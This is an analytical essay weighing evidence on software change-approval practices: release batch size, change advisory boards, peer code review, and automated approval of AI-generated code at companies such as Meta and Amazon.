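At Facebook, Savor and colleagues plotted monthly failures against monthly deployments from 2008 to 2014, a period when the number of developers grew twentyfold. Each additional 10,000 deployments was associated with about 4 more critical failures, 13 of medium priority and 61 of low priority. Frequent small releases were evidently compatible with very few serious failures. But the study had no comparison group that released in large batches, and Facebook was also investing heavily in automation. Quality fell while output per developer surged from early 2009 to mid-2010, and the company gave up some productivity to restore it.

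OANDA comes closest to a direct comparison. It updated its trading system continuously on its own servers, but it also supplied the system to several large banks, which didn't allow continuous updates. Each release to the banks therefore contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues report that failures found during these releases were significantly harder to trace to a cause. Developers had moved on to much newer versions and resented fixing obsolete code. The large releases also made people anxious and led to much more testing, which makes each release more work and gives people more reason to release less often.

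This is good evidence about diagnosis, because the underlying software was the same in both cases. But it consists of the engineers' recollections, and OANDA kept no database of failures that could confirm them. Several authors worked at the two companies and supported continuous deployment, so they may have remembered its advantages more readily than its problems.

### AI-generated code

AI coding tools increase the number of changes that arrive each day. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify's developers merged each month more than doubled, and that the company revised its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks in response. If the flow of changes doubles and the cost of an approval stays the same, the batch size with the lowest total cost grows by a factor of √2, from 20 to 28 in the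 earlier example. The change fail rate then rises from 33% to 43%, even if the AI's code is as reliable as the code people wrote before.

DORA's survey findings could fit this. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that in 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, which is marketing material, states without qualification that batch size was the mechanism. That is plausible, since larger batches would both slow delivery and raise the failure rate, but the association doesn't establish it.

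The 2025 survey, with nearly 5,000 respondents, makes the explanation less certain. AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Throughput includes deployment frequency, so teams that use more AI may be releasing more often. Their releases could still be getting larger if the number of changes is growing faster than the number of releases, but we can't assume that it is. We also can't compare the size of the effects across the two years. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that the 2025 figures are in standard deviations, and described the improvements as real but "not a huge improvement".

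DORA measures instability by the change fail rate and the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs. Both are calculated per deployment, so both rise when releases get larger. In the example of 1,000 changes, if each failed release needs one repair, repairs make up 25% of deployments when each release contains 20 changes and under 4% when each contains 2.

Google Cloud (2025), which runs DORA, instead argues that a larger volume of changes causes instability when teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. In that case individual changes would fail more often, perhaps because reviewers have less time for each one. Failures per change would stay level if larger releases were the only cause, so measuring them would distinguish the two explanations. DORA does have evidence that the instability is harmful. It found no sign that AI adoption weakens the association between instability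 and problems such as burnout and poor product performance.

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other firms, analysed nearly 28 million runs from September 2025, and the results suggest that work is piling up before release (CircleCI, 2026). According to Thoughtworks (2026), which sponsored the report, the median team's activity rose 15% over the year on feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, and fell 7% on the main branch, where they combine those changes. Feature-branch activity per main-branch run therefore rose about 24%, which is consistent with developers combining more work at a time. The success rate on the main branch fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. This figure isn't a change fail rate, because a failed run often means that a test caught a problem before release. The success rate is also measured per run, so it would fall if each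 run contained more changes.

DORA's AI Capabilities Model of December 2025 lists working in small batches among seven capabilities that help teams benefit from AI. According to a Japanese news article about the model, @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026), small batches help because AI easily produces large blocks of code, which are hard to review and test. Another @IT article, *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), summarises DORA's 2026 report on the financial returns from AI coding. According to that report, testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster.

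These two pieces of advice depend on each other. A $400 approval gives a team a good reason to bundle its changes, and a stronger one as AI produces more of them. If the number of changes doubles, the fixed cost of an approval has to halve to keep the cheapest release size at 20 changes.

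## What boards and peer reviewers catch

An approval that costs $400 may still be worth having if it stops enough bad changes. The delivery surveys don't show how many changes boards stop. The FCA's February 2021 review of technology change in finance is better evidence because it uses firms' own records of changes and incidents. It found that boards approved more than nine in ten of the major changes they reviewed. An approval rate is weak evidence of whether boards work, though critics take this one as a sign that they don't. Research on code review gives a better idea of what each kind of approver can notice.

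### Incident rates in UK finance

The FCA collected 18 measurements from each of 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance), including how many changes of each type the firm made in 2019 and how many incidents resulted. An incident is an interruption to a service, a drop in its quality, or the failure of a component that hasn't affected the service yet. Four more firms gave the FCA their complete logs, and it also used questionnaires and workshops.

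| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The incident totals are inconsistent. The main text gives 13,767 incidents and an annex gives nearly 20,000, while 1.6% of a million changes would be 16,000. The larger totals may include the four extra firms, though this is a guess because the FCA doesn't explain the difference. An average of 35,000 changes at each of 23 firms comes to only 805,000, and 13,767 incidents would be 1.7% of that, which is close to 1.6%. The discrepancy hardly affects the main comparison, because even 20,000 incidents from a million changes would be a rate of 2%, well below the 3.8% for major changes.

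Major changes failed more than twice as often as other changes, even though they usually needed a board's approval. This isn't evidence against boards, because firms send boards their riskiest changes, which also confounds the surveys. People at the workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Size alone could account for the gap, since a major change equivalent to about 2.4 ordinary changes released together, each with a 1.6% chance of failing, would fail 3.8% of the time.

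The result for emergency changes is harder to reconcile with the case for boards. Firms made these changes in a hurry and with shortened checks, yet the changes failed about as often as changes in general. The FCA suggests that engineers may not have recorded a second incident because one was often already open, and that people may take more care in an emergency. Firms also used the label very differently. Some classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, which suggests that the category included a fair amount of ordinary work.

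Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. The FCA thought this raised questions about how well boards work as a check. It suggested that many play a "flight control" role instead, which presumably means they manage the timing of changes without judging their quality. The law firm Osborne Clarke went further and described a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

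### Results that favour formal oversight

Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. A process may well work better once people are used to it. But firms also reviewed their arrangements after studying what had gone wrong, so a bad run of incidents could lead to new arrangements and produce the same correlation. Governance also covers much more than a board, including senior managers' oversight of projects, so we can't credit boards with the result.

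The FCA also found that firms using DevOps methods for more of their development had a slightly higher change failure rate, but the sample was too small for it to draw a firm conclusion. The same review found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, which is hard to reconcile with the DevOps result because frequent release is a central aim of DevOps. If firms logged each release as one change, part of the frequent releasers' advantage may come only from how changes were counted, as with DORA's fail rate.

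The FCA criticised peer review as well as boards, saying that manual testing and peer review, which firms relied on heavily, were both "prone to human error". This was a judgement, and the FCA gave no error rate for either, so it can't help us compare peer review with boards. Firms described fully automated testing as the gold standard but said it still needs human oversight.

Changes caused 7.4% of incidents that customers could notice, but 24% of all incidents that firms classed as highly severe. The FCA doesn't break severity down by type of change, so its figures can't show whether boards prevent the worst failures.

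### Why a 90% approval rate settles little

Suppose engineers submit 10,000 major changes to a board, and 5% of them would cause an incident. The board rejects 30% of these bad changes and 9% of the good ones. It therefore rejects 150 bad changes and 855 good ones, or about 10% of all submissions. Of the 8,995 changes that go live, 350 are bad, so 3.9% fail. Both the approval rate and the failure rate are close to what the FCA found.

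Now suppose only 3.9% of the submitted changes are bad, and the board rejects one in ten at random. Like the careful board, it approves 90% of changes, and 3.9% of those fail. The two rates alone can't distinguish these boards, even though the careful board stops 150 bad changes and the random one stops about 39, which it does only because it rejects a tenth of all changes.

The problem is that the firm observes two numbers and needs three. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, d the share of bad proposals that the board rejects, and r the share of all proposals that it rejects. Bad changes that go live make up p(1 − d) of all proposals, and approved changes make up 1 − r, so the observed fail rate is

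f = p(1 − d) / (1 − r)

With r at 10% and f at 3.9%, p(1 − d) must be about 3.5%. Many combinations of p and d satisfy this.

| Proposals that are bad | Bad proposals the board rejects | Good proposals the board rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | None | 10.4% |
| 3.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 9% |
| 7% | 50% | 7% |
| 13.5% | 74% | None |

A board with these approval and fail rates could be catching none of the bad changes or nearly three-quarters of them. The approval rate sets an upper limit, because a board can't catch more bad changes than it rejects. At 95% approval and the same fail rate, the limit falls to under 60%, and if a firm's board rejects nothing, its vote doesn't catch any bad changes.

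To narrow this down, a firm would need to know what would have happened to the rejected changes. It could get partial evidence by asking board members to score each change for risk before they vote, then checking whether approved changes with high scores fail more often. The lottery board's scores would not predict failures among approved changes, so if another board's scores do, its members probably also have some ability to pick out bad changes to reject.

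Even the careful board in the example rejects nearly six good changes for every bad one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad change would do compared with the wrongful rejections. If a rejection usually means a week's delay and another form, six of them could easily be worthwhile to prevent a failure in a payments system, though probably not to prevent a broken link on a careers page.

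### Deterrence and revision

A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything. Suppose 8% of changes would be bad without outside review. Engineers expect the board to ask about testing and the plan for undoing the change, so they fix or abandon half of the bad ones before submitting them. The board then approves every change it receives. About 4% of those are bad, so the board has roughly halved the number of failures.

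Boards also improve some changes during the meeting. If members ask for one more test, or move a change from Friday afternoon to Sunday morning, and then approve it, the firm may well record only the approval. The 90% figure includes both these changes and those approved without discussion.

These effects are plausible, but they may not require a committee. A form that asks for a test plan might make engineers write one even if no board ever met. Peer review can have the same effect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft, one manager said that people write better code when they have to explain it to peers, and that she valued this more than the review's result. Expecting a review can also do harm if it leads engineers to understate a change's risk.

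### What a teammate can see

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or an unusual case the author had overlooked. Six comments were about high-level problems and five were about security. Suggestions for making code cleaner or easier to read were twice as common as comments about defects.

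These percentages don't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. The 78 comments about defects in 200 discussions could have prevented many failures, and the researchers had no count of the defects that reviewers missed. But the comments suggest that peer review is better at finding small mistakes than flaws in the design. Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on it for quality assurance. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

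The main difficulty was understanding the change. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. One explained that these reviewers are more likely to find subtle defects, while reviewers who don't know the files comment on naming and style. A reviewer often has to read much more code than the change itself to judge even a small change to unfamiliar code. The author's description is of limited help, and one developer complained that people describe one thing when they are doing several.

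All of these problems are worse with a distant board. Its members are outsiders who usually judge a change from a written request, and WashU IT, for example, doesn't require the request to include the code. A board member might still notice that the plan for undoing the change wouldn't work, but would have to read the code to notice a wrong condition in it.

Boards also don't have time to read much code. Guidelines for code review suggest a limit of 200 lines an hour, so a two-hour meeting could cover 400 lines. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million reviewed changes at Google, where the median change is about 24 lines long. The meeting could cover about 17 changes of that size, while Google's developers make more than 20,000 changes every working day.

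Google manages this volume by keeping changes small and usually requiring only one reviewer. The median review takes less than four hours. Earlier research on other projects had suggested that two is the best number of reviewers for finding defects, so Google may be accepting some extra misses in return for speed. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find bugs. The study is good evidence that a very large company can have a colleague read nearly every change without long delays, but it doesn't measure how many failures this prevents.

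### What a board can see

A teammate who understands the code may know nothing about other teams' plans. Suppose the database team plans to restart a server on Saturday night, and the payroll team plans to run a long data conversion on the same server that evening. Each plan is sound by itself, and a colleague on either team would approve it. A board that sees both requests could spot the clash from the dates, without reading any code. It would then move one of the changes and approve both, so its rejection rate wouldn't include the problem it prevented.

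Firms told the FCA that the most consistent risk factor in high-risk projects was dependence on other projects delivering their objectives. Firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to work out what a change might affect. Both findings support having someone look across teams, but they don't show that this requires a weekly meeting with the power to refuse changes, because a team could consult the relevant specialists directly.

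A shared calendar might catch the clash over the server. It wouldn't catch two updates that need opposite settings of the same parameter, the example that engineers at OANDA and Facebook gave. A board might miss that too, unless both forms happened to mention the parameter. Testing the two updates together is probably the most reliable way to find such a clash.

Some clashes are invisible to everyone inside the firm. Third parties, such as software suppliers, accounted for 18% of all the incidents that financial firms reported to the FCA in 2019. Changes caused 22% of those, or about 4% of all incidents. Most of the firms in the review didn't track third parties' changes, so neither a board nor a colleague could have checked them.

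### Coverage, speed and discussion

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested whether better-reviewed code has fewer defects. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, which developers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical models also accounted for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

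The first measure was coverage, the share of changes that had gone through review. Components with higher coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the association was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.1.0, about 11% of the fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 35% of the rest. However, coverage was not a significant predictor once the model included component size and occasional contributors.

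In Qt 5.0.0 the raw gap was much smaller, at 18% against 23%, yet coverage was significant. One reason may be a group of nine components that had many defects and almost no review. Developers had built their basic features in an experimental area of the project with lax rules. Building them there may also have made the code unreliable, so lack of review may not fully explain the defects.

McIntosh and colleagues also looked only at components with full review coverage, to see whether the quality of review mattered. They measured three signs of a careless review: the author was the only person to approve the change, the approval came faster than 200 lines an hour, or nobody commented. They left out VTK because it had too few fully reviewed components. A lack of discussion was associated with more defects in all three remaining releases, while self-approval and hasty approval were each significant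 in one.

The headline result is that poor participation in review goes with up to five additional defects per component, but this is an extreme case. It applies to Qt 5.0.0 components in which authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes, effectively without review. The calculation also rounds every fraction of a defect up to a whole one. In Qt components where more than 71% of changes drew no comment, the estimate was at least two additional defects.

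Neglect could explain part of this, because neglected code could get both poor reviews and poor maintenance. Some of the least-discussed components in Qt existed only to support programs written for the previous version, and the team's attention may have moved to newer features. Still, the association with discussion held after the researchers adjusted for earlier defects and occasional contributors, adjustments that should account for some of the neglect.

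*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), an extended version of the research, also found a link between software quality and reviewers' expertise in the code. This agrees with what Microsoft's programmers said about familiar files. Together, the results suggest that replacing a board with a colleague who approves changes without reading them would gain little except speed. To find out whether its reviews are worth having, an organisation should look at how many changes prompt questions and who asks them.

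### Review when AI writes the code

AI coding tools make careful review harder to sustain because the number of changes grows faster than the number of people who can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 output per developer had doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

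Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reading everything at the same speed would have taken each reviewer roughly three and a half times as long as before, and reviewers didn't spend that much time.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By the end |
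|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer was still doing about as much careful review as before. The share of pull requests with a human comment nearly halved, but the total had tripled, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

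The quality measures barely changed. He and colleagues found that reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. If human comments had been preventing many serious faults, we might expect reverts to rise as those comments became less frequent.

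Several things could explain why they didn't. Human comments may never have prevented many serious faults, which would fit the Microsoft finding that most comments are about other things. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Or the measures may be too coarse, since He and colleagues warn that they miss outages, defects that nobody reverts, and code that becomes harder to maintain. Two weeks is also a short time for a defect to be found, whereas the study of Qt and ITK allowed six months. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but a slow decline is still quite possible.

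The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. In repositories created before 2022, adopting AI was associated with a much smaller gain in output, and the gain wasn't statistically significant.

When people did review AI-authored code, they still scrutinised it. Compared with the same author's other pull requests in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

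## Approving kinds of change instead of single changes

An organisation can approve a class of changes in advance, so that later changes in the class go live without human review as long as they stay within set limits. This works well if the changes in the class are alike, but a record of past successes is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

### Standard changes

The standard change is the usual form of class approval. Suppose a board spends $4,000 of staff time examining a procedure for updating virus signatures, and the firm then runs the procedure 1,000 times. Approval costs $4 per update, compared with $400 if each update needed its own request, as in the earlier example. Further updates add no approval cost and don't wait for a meeting, so engineers have no reason to bundle them.

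Approving kinds of change also saves reviewers' attention for other changes. DORA lists "treating all changes equally" among the common mistakes in change approval, because reviewers then have less time for the changes that need real thought. It recommends flagging high-risk changes early so that they get extra scrutiny.

Approving a kind of change is difficult because the board must approve a rule before it has seen the cases the rule will cover. Someone then has to decide whether each new change falls within the rule's limits, and that person is often the engineer who would like to skip the board. Meta has built software that makes this decision instead.

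### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some code changes and merges them into the shared code without human review. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. In a year, the average change that a person merged roughly doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together imply about three times as many lines per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents.

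RADAR first checks whether a person or a program wrote the change and, if it was a program, which one. The source determines what people approve in advance and what RADAR checks each time.

| Source of the change | What people approve in advance | What RADAR checks each time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code transformation | The transformation | Basic exclusions only |
| Transformation written by a language model | The tool's configuration | Exclusions, risk score and AI review |
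| Recurring AI task | The task, which also needs a good 60-day record | The same three checks, plus a daily cap |
| A person | Which authors and files qualify | The same three checks, with a stricter risk limit |

A fixed transformation is a program that makes the same edit wherever it finds a certain pattern, for example replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one. Much as with a standard change, people examine the transformation once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review.

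When a language model writes the edits, they can differ from file to file, so approving the instructions doesn't determine what the model will write. RADAR therefore requires each change to pass three checks. It first excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and anything that requires additional reviewers. The change's risk score must then fall below a limit. Finally, a language model reads the edits and sorts them into categories. Removing unused code and adding tests count as safe, while logic errors and security holes are among the risk signals. The model can approve the change only if every edit is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If there is any risk signal, the change goes to a person.

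The recurring tasks come from RACER, an AI coding tool that works from saved prompts called runbooks. One runbook might simplify complicated functions and another might fix broken tests. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. It also needs few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of landed changes, which Adams and colleagues don't specify. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes so that no single one overloads the system. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

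RADAR approves a recurring task as a class but still checks each change, and the task loses its approval if its record gets worse. An ordinary standard change isn't checked each time it is made.

The limits are tightest for changes that people write. By default, only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify, and the author must hold an eligible job and belong to a team with an on-call rota. If the change passes, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that also passes a stricter second check can skip the later review. Parts of Meta can choose their own limits, and one has effectively switched off the risk-score limit for changes written by programs, relying on the AI reviewer instead.

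### Risk scores and code freezes

Meta's risk score comes from a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. What this means for a reviewer depends on how many changes cause incidents. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, puts the share that cause outages at about two in a thousand.

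At that rate, 100,000 changes include 200 bad ones. The score flags 10,000 changes, of which 120 are bad, so a reviewer reads about 82 harmless changes for every bad one. The other 90,000 changes contain 80 bad ones, a rate of 0.09%. The score is therefore more useful for choosing changes that can skip review than for predicting which ones will fail. This many false alarms are tolerable if a colleague just takes another look at each flagged change, but they would be hard to justify if flagged changes were refused.

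Meta developed these scores to replace code freezes, periods when developers can't land changes. It used freezes at times such as Black Friday, when many people use its services and fewer engineers are available to fix them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice changed. Release engineers originally decided what to freeze, but there were too many changes to judge. Experts then listed risky parts of the code, and Meta froze every change to them, even edits to comments. Meta next adopted a statistical model with about a dozen inputs, including the author's experience and whether the same file had caused an incident before. With this model, Meta holds back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, and 10% or 50% at more sensitive times. A developer whose change exceeds the limit can reduce its risk, wait for the freeze to end, or ask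 a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues tested several models on about 181,000 past changes, 305 of which had caused severe incidents. The best was a language model they had trained on earlier changes and their outcomes. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught | Changes held per one caught |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | About 113 |
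| Riskiest 10% | 42.3% | About 141 |
| Riskiest 50% | 88.5% | About 336 |
| All (a full freeze) | 100% | About 595 |

The averages understate how wasteful a full freeze is. Extending a freeze from the riskiest half of changes to all of them means holding about 91,000 more changes to catch the last 35 bad ones, or roughly 2,600 for each bad one. The held changes also pile up, which creates the batching problem described earlier.

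"Caught" means only that the model would have held the change. If a developer waits from Friday to Monday and then lands the same faulty code, the incident happens on Monday instead. The delay could still help, because more engineers are at work on Monday to fix it, but the table doesn't show how many incidents a hold would prevent.

The best model in 2024 caught 42% of incident-causing changes by holding the riskiest 10% of all changes, and 39% when Abreu and colleagues tried it in another part of Meta. Liu and colleagues still cite "over 40%" in July 2026. The 60% in the RADAR paper may come from a newer model, but Adams and colleagues report no test that supports it, so the figure of about 40% is safer to rely on.

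*DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) tested a similar score on open-source projects. The 10% of changes scored riskiest contained 50.3% of the changes that introduced bugs. Rigby and Mockus also worked on Meta's studies, so this isn't a fully independent check. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 19% of the test changes introduced bugs. If so, the 5% scored riskiest could contain at most 26% of those changes, but the paper reports 31.5%.

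Amazon's Prime Video has the same problem with freezes during live sport. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that its freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. Their model assesses risk from the code being changed and doesn't use the developer's history, partly for privacy. In a test on 149 risky changes and 2,831 others, it flagged 79% of the risky ones. Of all the changes it flagged, 93% were risky, so there were about nine false alarms.

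These results look far better than Meta's, but much of the difference comes from how common bad changes are. If the Prime Video model kept the same error rates where only two changes in a thousand were bad, about 32% of its flags would be correct instead of 93%. Its test was also easier because Kurup and colleagues mixed the dates, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it had to judge. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on older changes and tested them on newer ones, as in real use. Kurup and colleagues plan to try their model during live events without letting it affect releases, and they intend it to flag changes for people rather than block them.

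Their model did much worse at identifying risky changes when it used only measures of how much code had changed than when it used only measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply its conditions are nested. The scores were 0.565 and 0.809 on a scale that combines the share of risky changes found with the share of flags that were correct. A rule that approves any change under 20 lines might therefore approve some risky ones, even though small changes are easier to review.

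### RADAR's results

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. With so many changes, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

They also don't show that RADAR reviews changes better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, and this selection could plausibly account for the whole gap. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safer half of the changes contained only 11.5% of those that caused severe incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the riskier half's. RADAR filters further by excluding sensitive code, favouring routine jobs such as removing unused code, and dropping AI tasks that have recently caused an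 incident.

The difference between the two results fits this explanation. Meta trained the risk score mainly to predict incidents, and the gap is much larger for incidents than for reverts. Adams and colleagues acknowledge in their threats-to-validity section that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other differences could influence the results.

A fair comparison would take changes that RADAR was ready to approve and send a random half of them to human reviewers. It would need a very large number of changes because incidents are rare. If other changes cause two incidents per thousand, a fiftieth of that rate is one in 25,000, so all 535,290 reviewed changes would have produced only about 21 incidents. Comparing reverts would take fewer changes because they are more common, though some reverts are only precautions.

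According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it probably means that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This would fit the earlier finding that reviewers seldom comment on serious defects. The result is encouraging for Meta, but it relies on the experts' judgement in hindsight and perhaps only a couple of dozen cases.

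Adams and colleagues calculate both rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land, which makes the rates harder to interpret. The paper doesn't say whether they counted incidents and reverts only from changes that RADAR landed, or also from changes that it passed to people and people then approved. If they counted only those from changes RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times higher. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate just over half. If they also counted those from changes people approved, the rates partly measure human review.

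It also doesn't separate the results by source. RACER lands about 3,000 changes a week, far fewer than RADAR can review in a day, so most of RADAR's work must come from elsewhere. Fixed transformations and changes written by people could account for much of the good record. A company that wants to let AI-written changes skip human review needs the rate for those changes alone.

Meta also relaxed its risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this allowed more automatic approvals without making the system less safe. But they report only the later approval rate (60.31%) and the incident and revert rates for the two periods combined, so incidents could have doubled after the limit changed and still been rare overall.

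The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The paper doesn't give the underlying times. The figure most likely means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70%.

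Time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. If review is part of the total, that cut can't by itself shorten a typical change's total time by 70% or more, so some of the gain must have another cause. The changes RADAR handles may be simpler and need fewer revisions. Routine changes probably land faster under RADAR, but the paper doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing the human reviewer.

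### Amazon's disputed rule for AI-assisted changes

A company can also require more scrutiny for a whole class of changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done this after outages on its shopping site. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which repeated the report.

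Amazon denies this. It told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon also says in its published reply that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. A later Fortune article (2026) gives some reason to doubt that AI was such a small factor. It notes that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents, and that the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. But this doesn't confirm the approval rule, so the rule can't serve as an example of what a large company does.

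Amazon has confirmed a different measure, "mandatory peer review for production access", which it introduced after a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. It blames the disruption on misconfigured access permissions. This class of change is defined by what an engineer can affect, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related shopping incident suggests an advantage of defining classes this way. Amazon says an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. No AI had written the code, so a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the incident.

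### Rare harms in an approved class

Even a fixed transformation can be dangerous in some places. Suppose a transformation replaces an old function with a faster one that returns the same records in a different order. The order doesn't matter in 999 places, but in the thousandth, a payroll program treats the first record as the latest salary. Someone who approved the transformation after reading fifty examples would probably have seen only harmless ones. The edit to the payroll program would also look the same as the others, so reviewing every edit might not help unless the reviewer also read the surrounding code.

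A clean record is less reassuring than it seems, particularly for a task that runs only a few times a day. If each change has probability p of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of no incidents in n changes is (1 − p)^n. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day can make at most 600 in 60 days. Even if its changes were as risky as the average change at Meta, with p at 0.2%, there would be a 30% chance of no incidents in all 600.

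We can also ask how many clean changes it takes to rule out a given incident rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n ≈ 3/p

It therefore takes about 1,500 changes without an incident to show that a runbook is safer than the average change. It takes about 75,000 incident-free changes to show that its rate is below one in 25,000, a fiftieth of the average. That would take 38 days for a runbook used for 2,000 changes a day, but more than twenty years for one used for 10 a day.

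The record may also come from conditions that no longer hold once approval is automatic. Before a runbook qualifies, people review its changes and fix some of the faults. Only 59% of the changes RACER lands go in without human revisions. A clean record from that period is therefore partly due to the reviewers, and it may not continue once they stop reviewing. RADAR's requirement for few human rejections helps a little, but it doesn't count changes that a reviewer corrected and then accepted. A new version of the underlying language model could also behave differently from the one that produced the record.

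Some faults take longer than 60 days to appear. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage in November 2026. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a particular kind of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage. A 60-day check would have found nothing wrong with it. (Woodruff attributes the failure to software that people wrote and reviewed in the usual way, so human review of each change doesn't reliably prevent such faults either.)

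The problem is worse when a failure can be severe. Suppose one change in 100,000 from an approved class causes a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per change, so a $20 review would be worthwhile if it caught even a quarter of these cases. Yet there is a 90% chance that the first 10,000 changes will cause no such loss, and the class will then look safe to approve automatically. For this kind of harm, the approver has to consider the worst that a permitted change could do, and may need to exclude changes to payroll or access permissions from the class.

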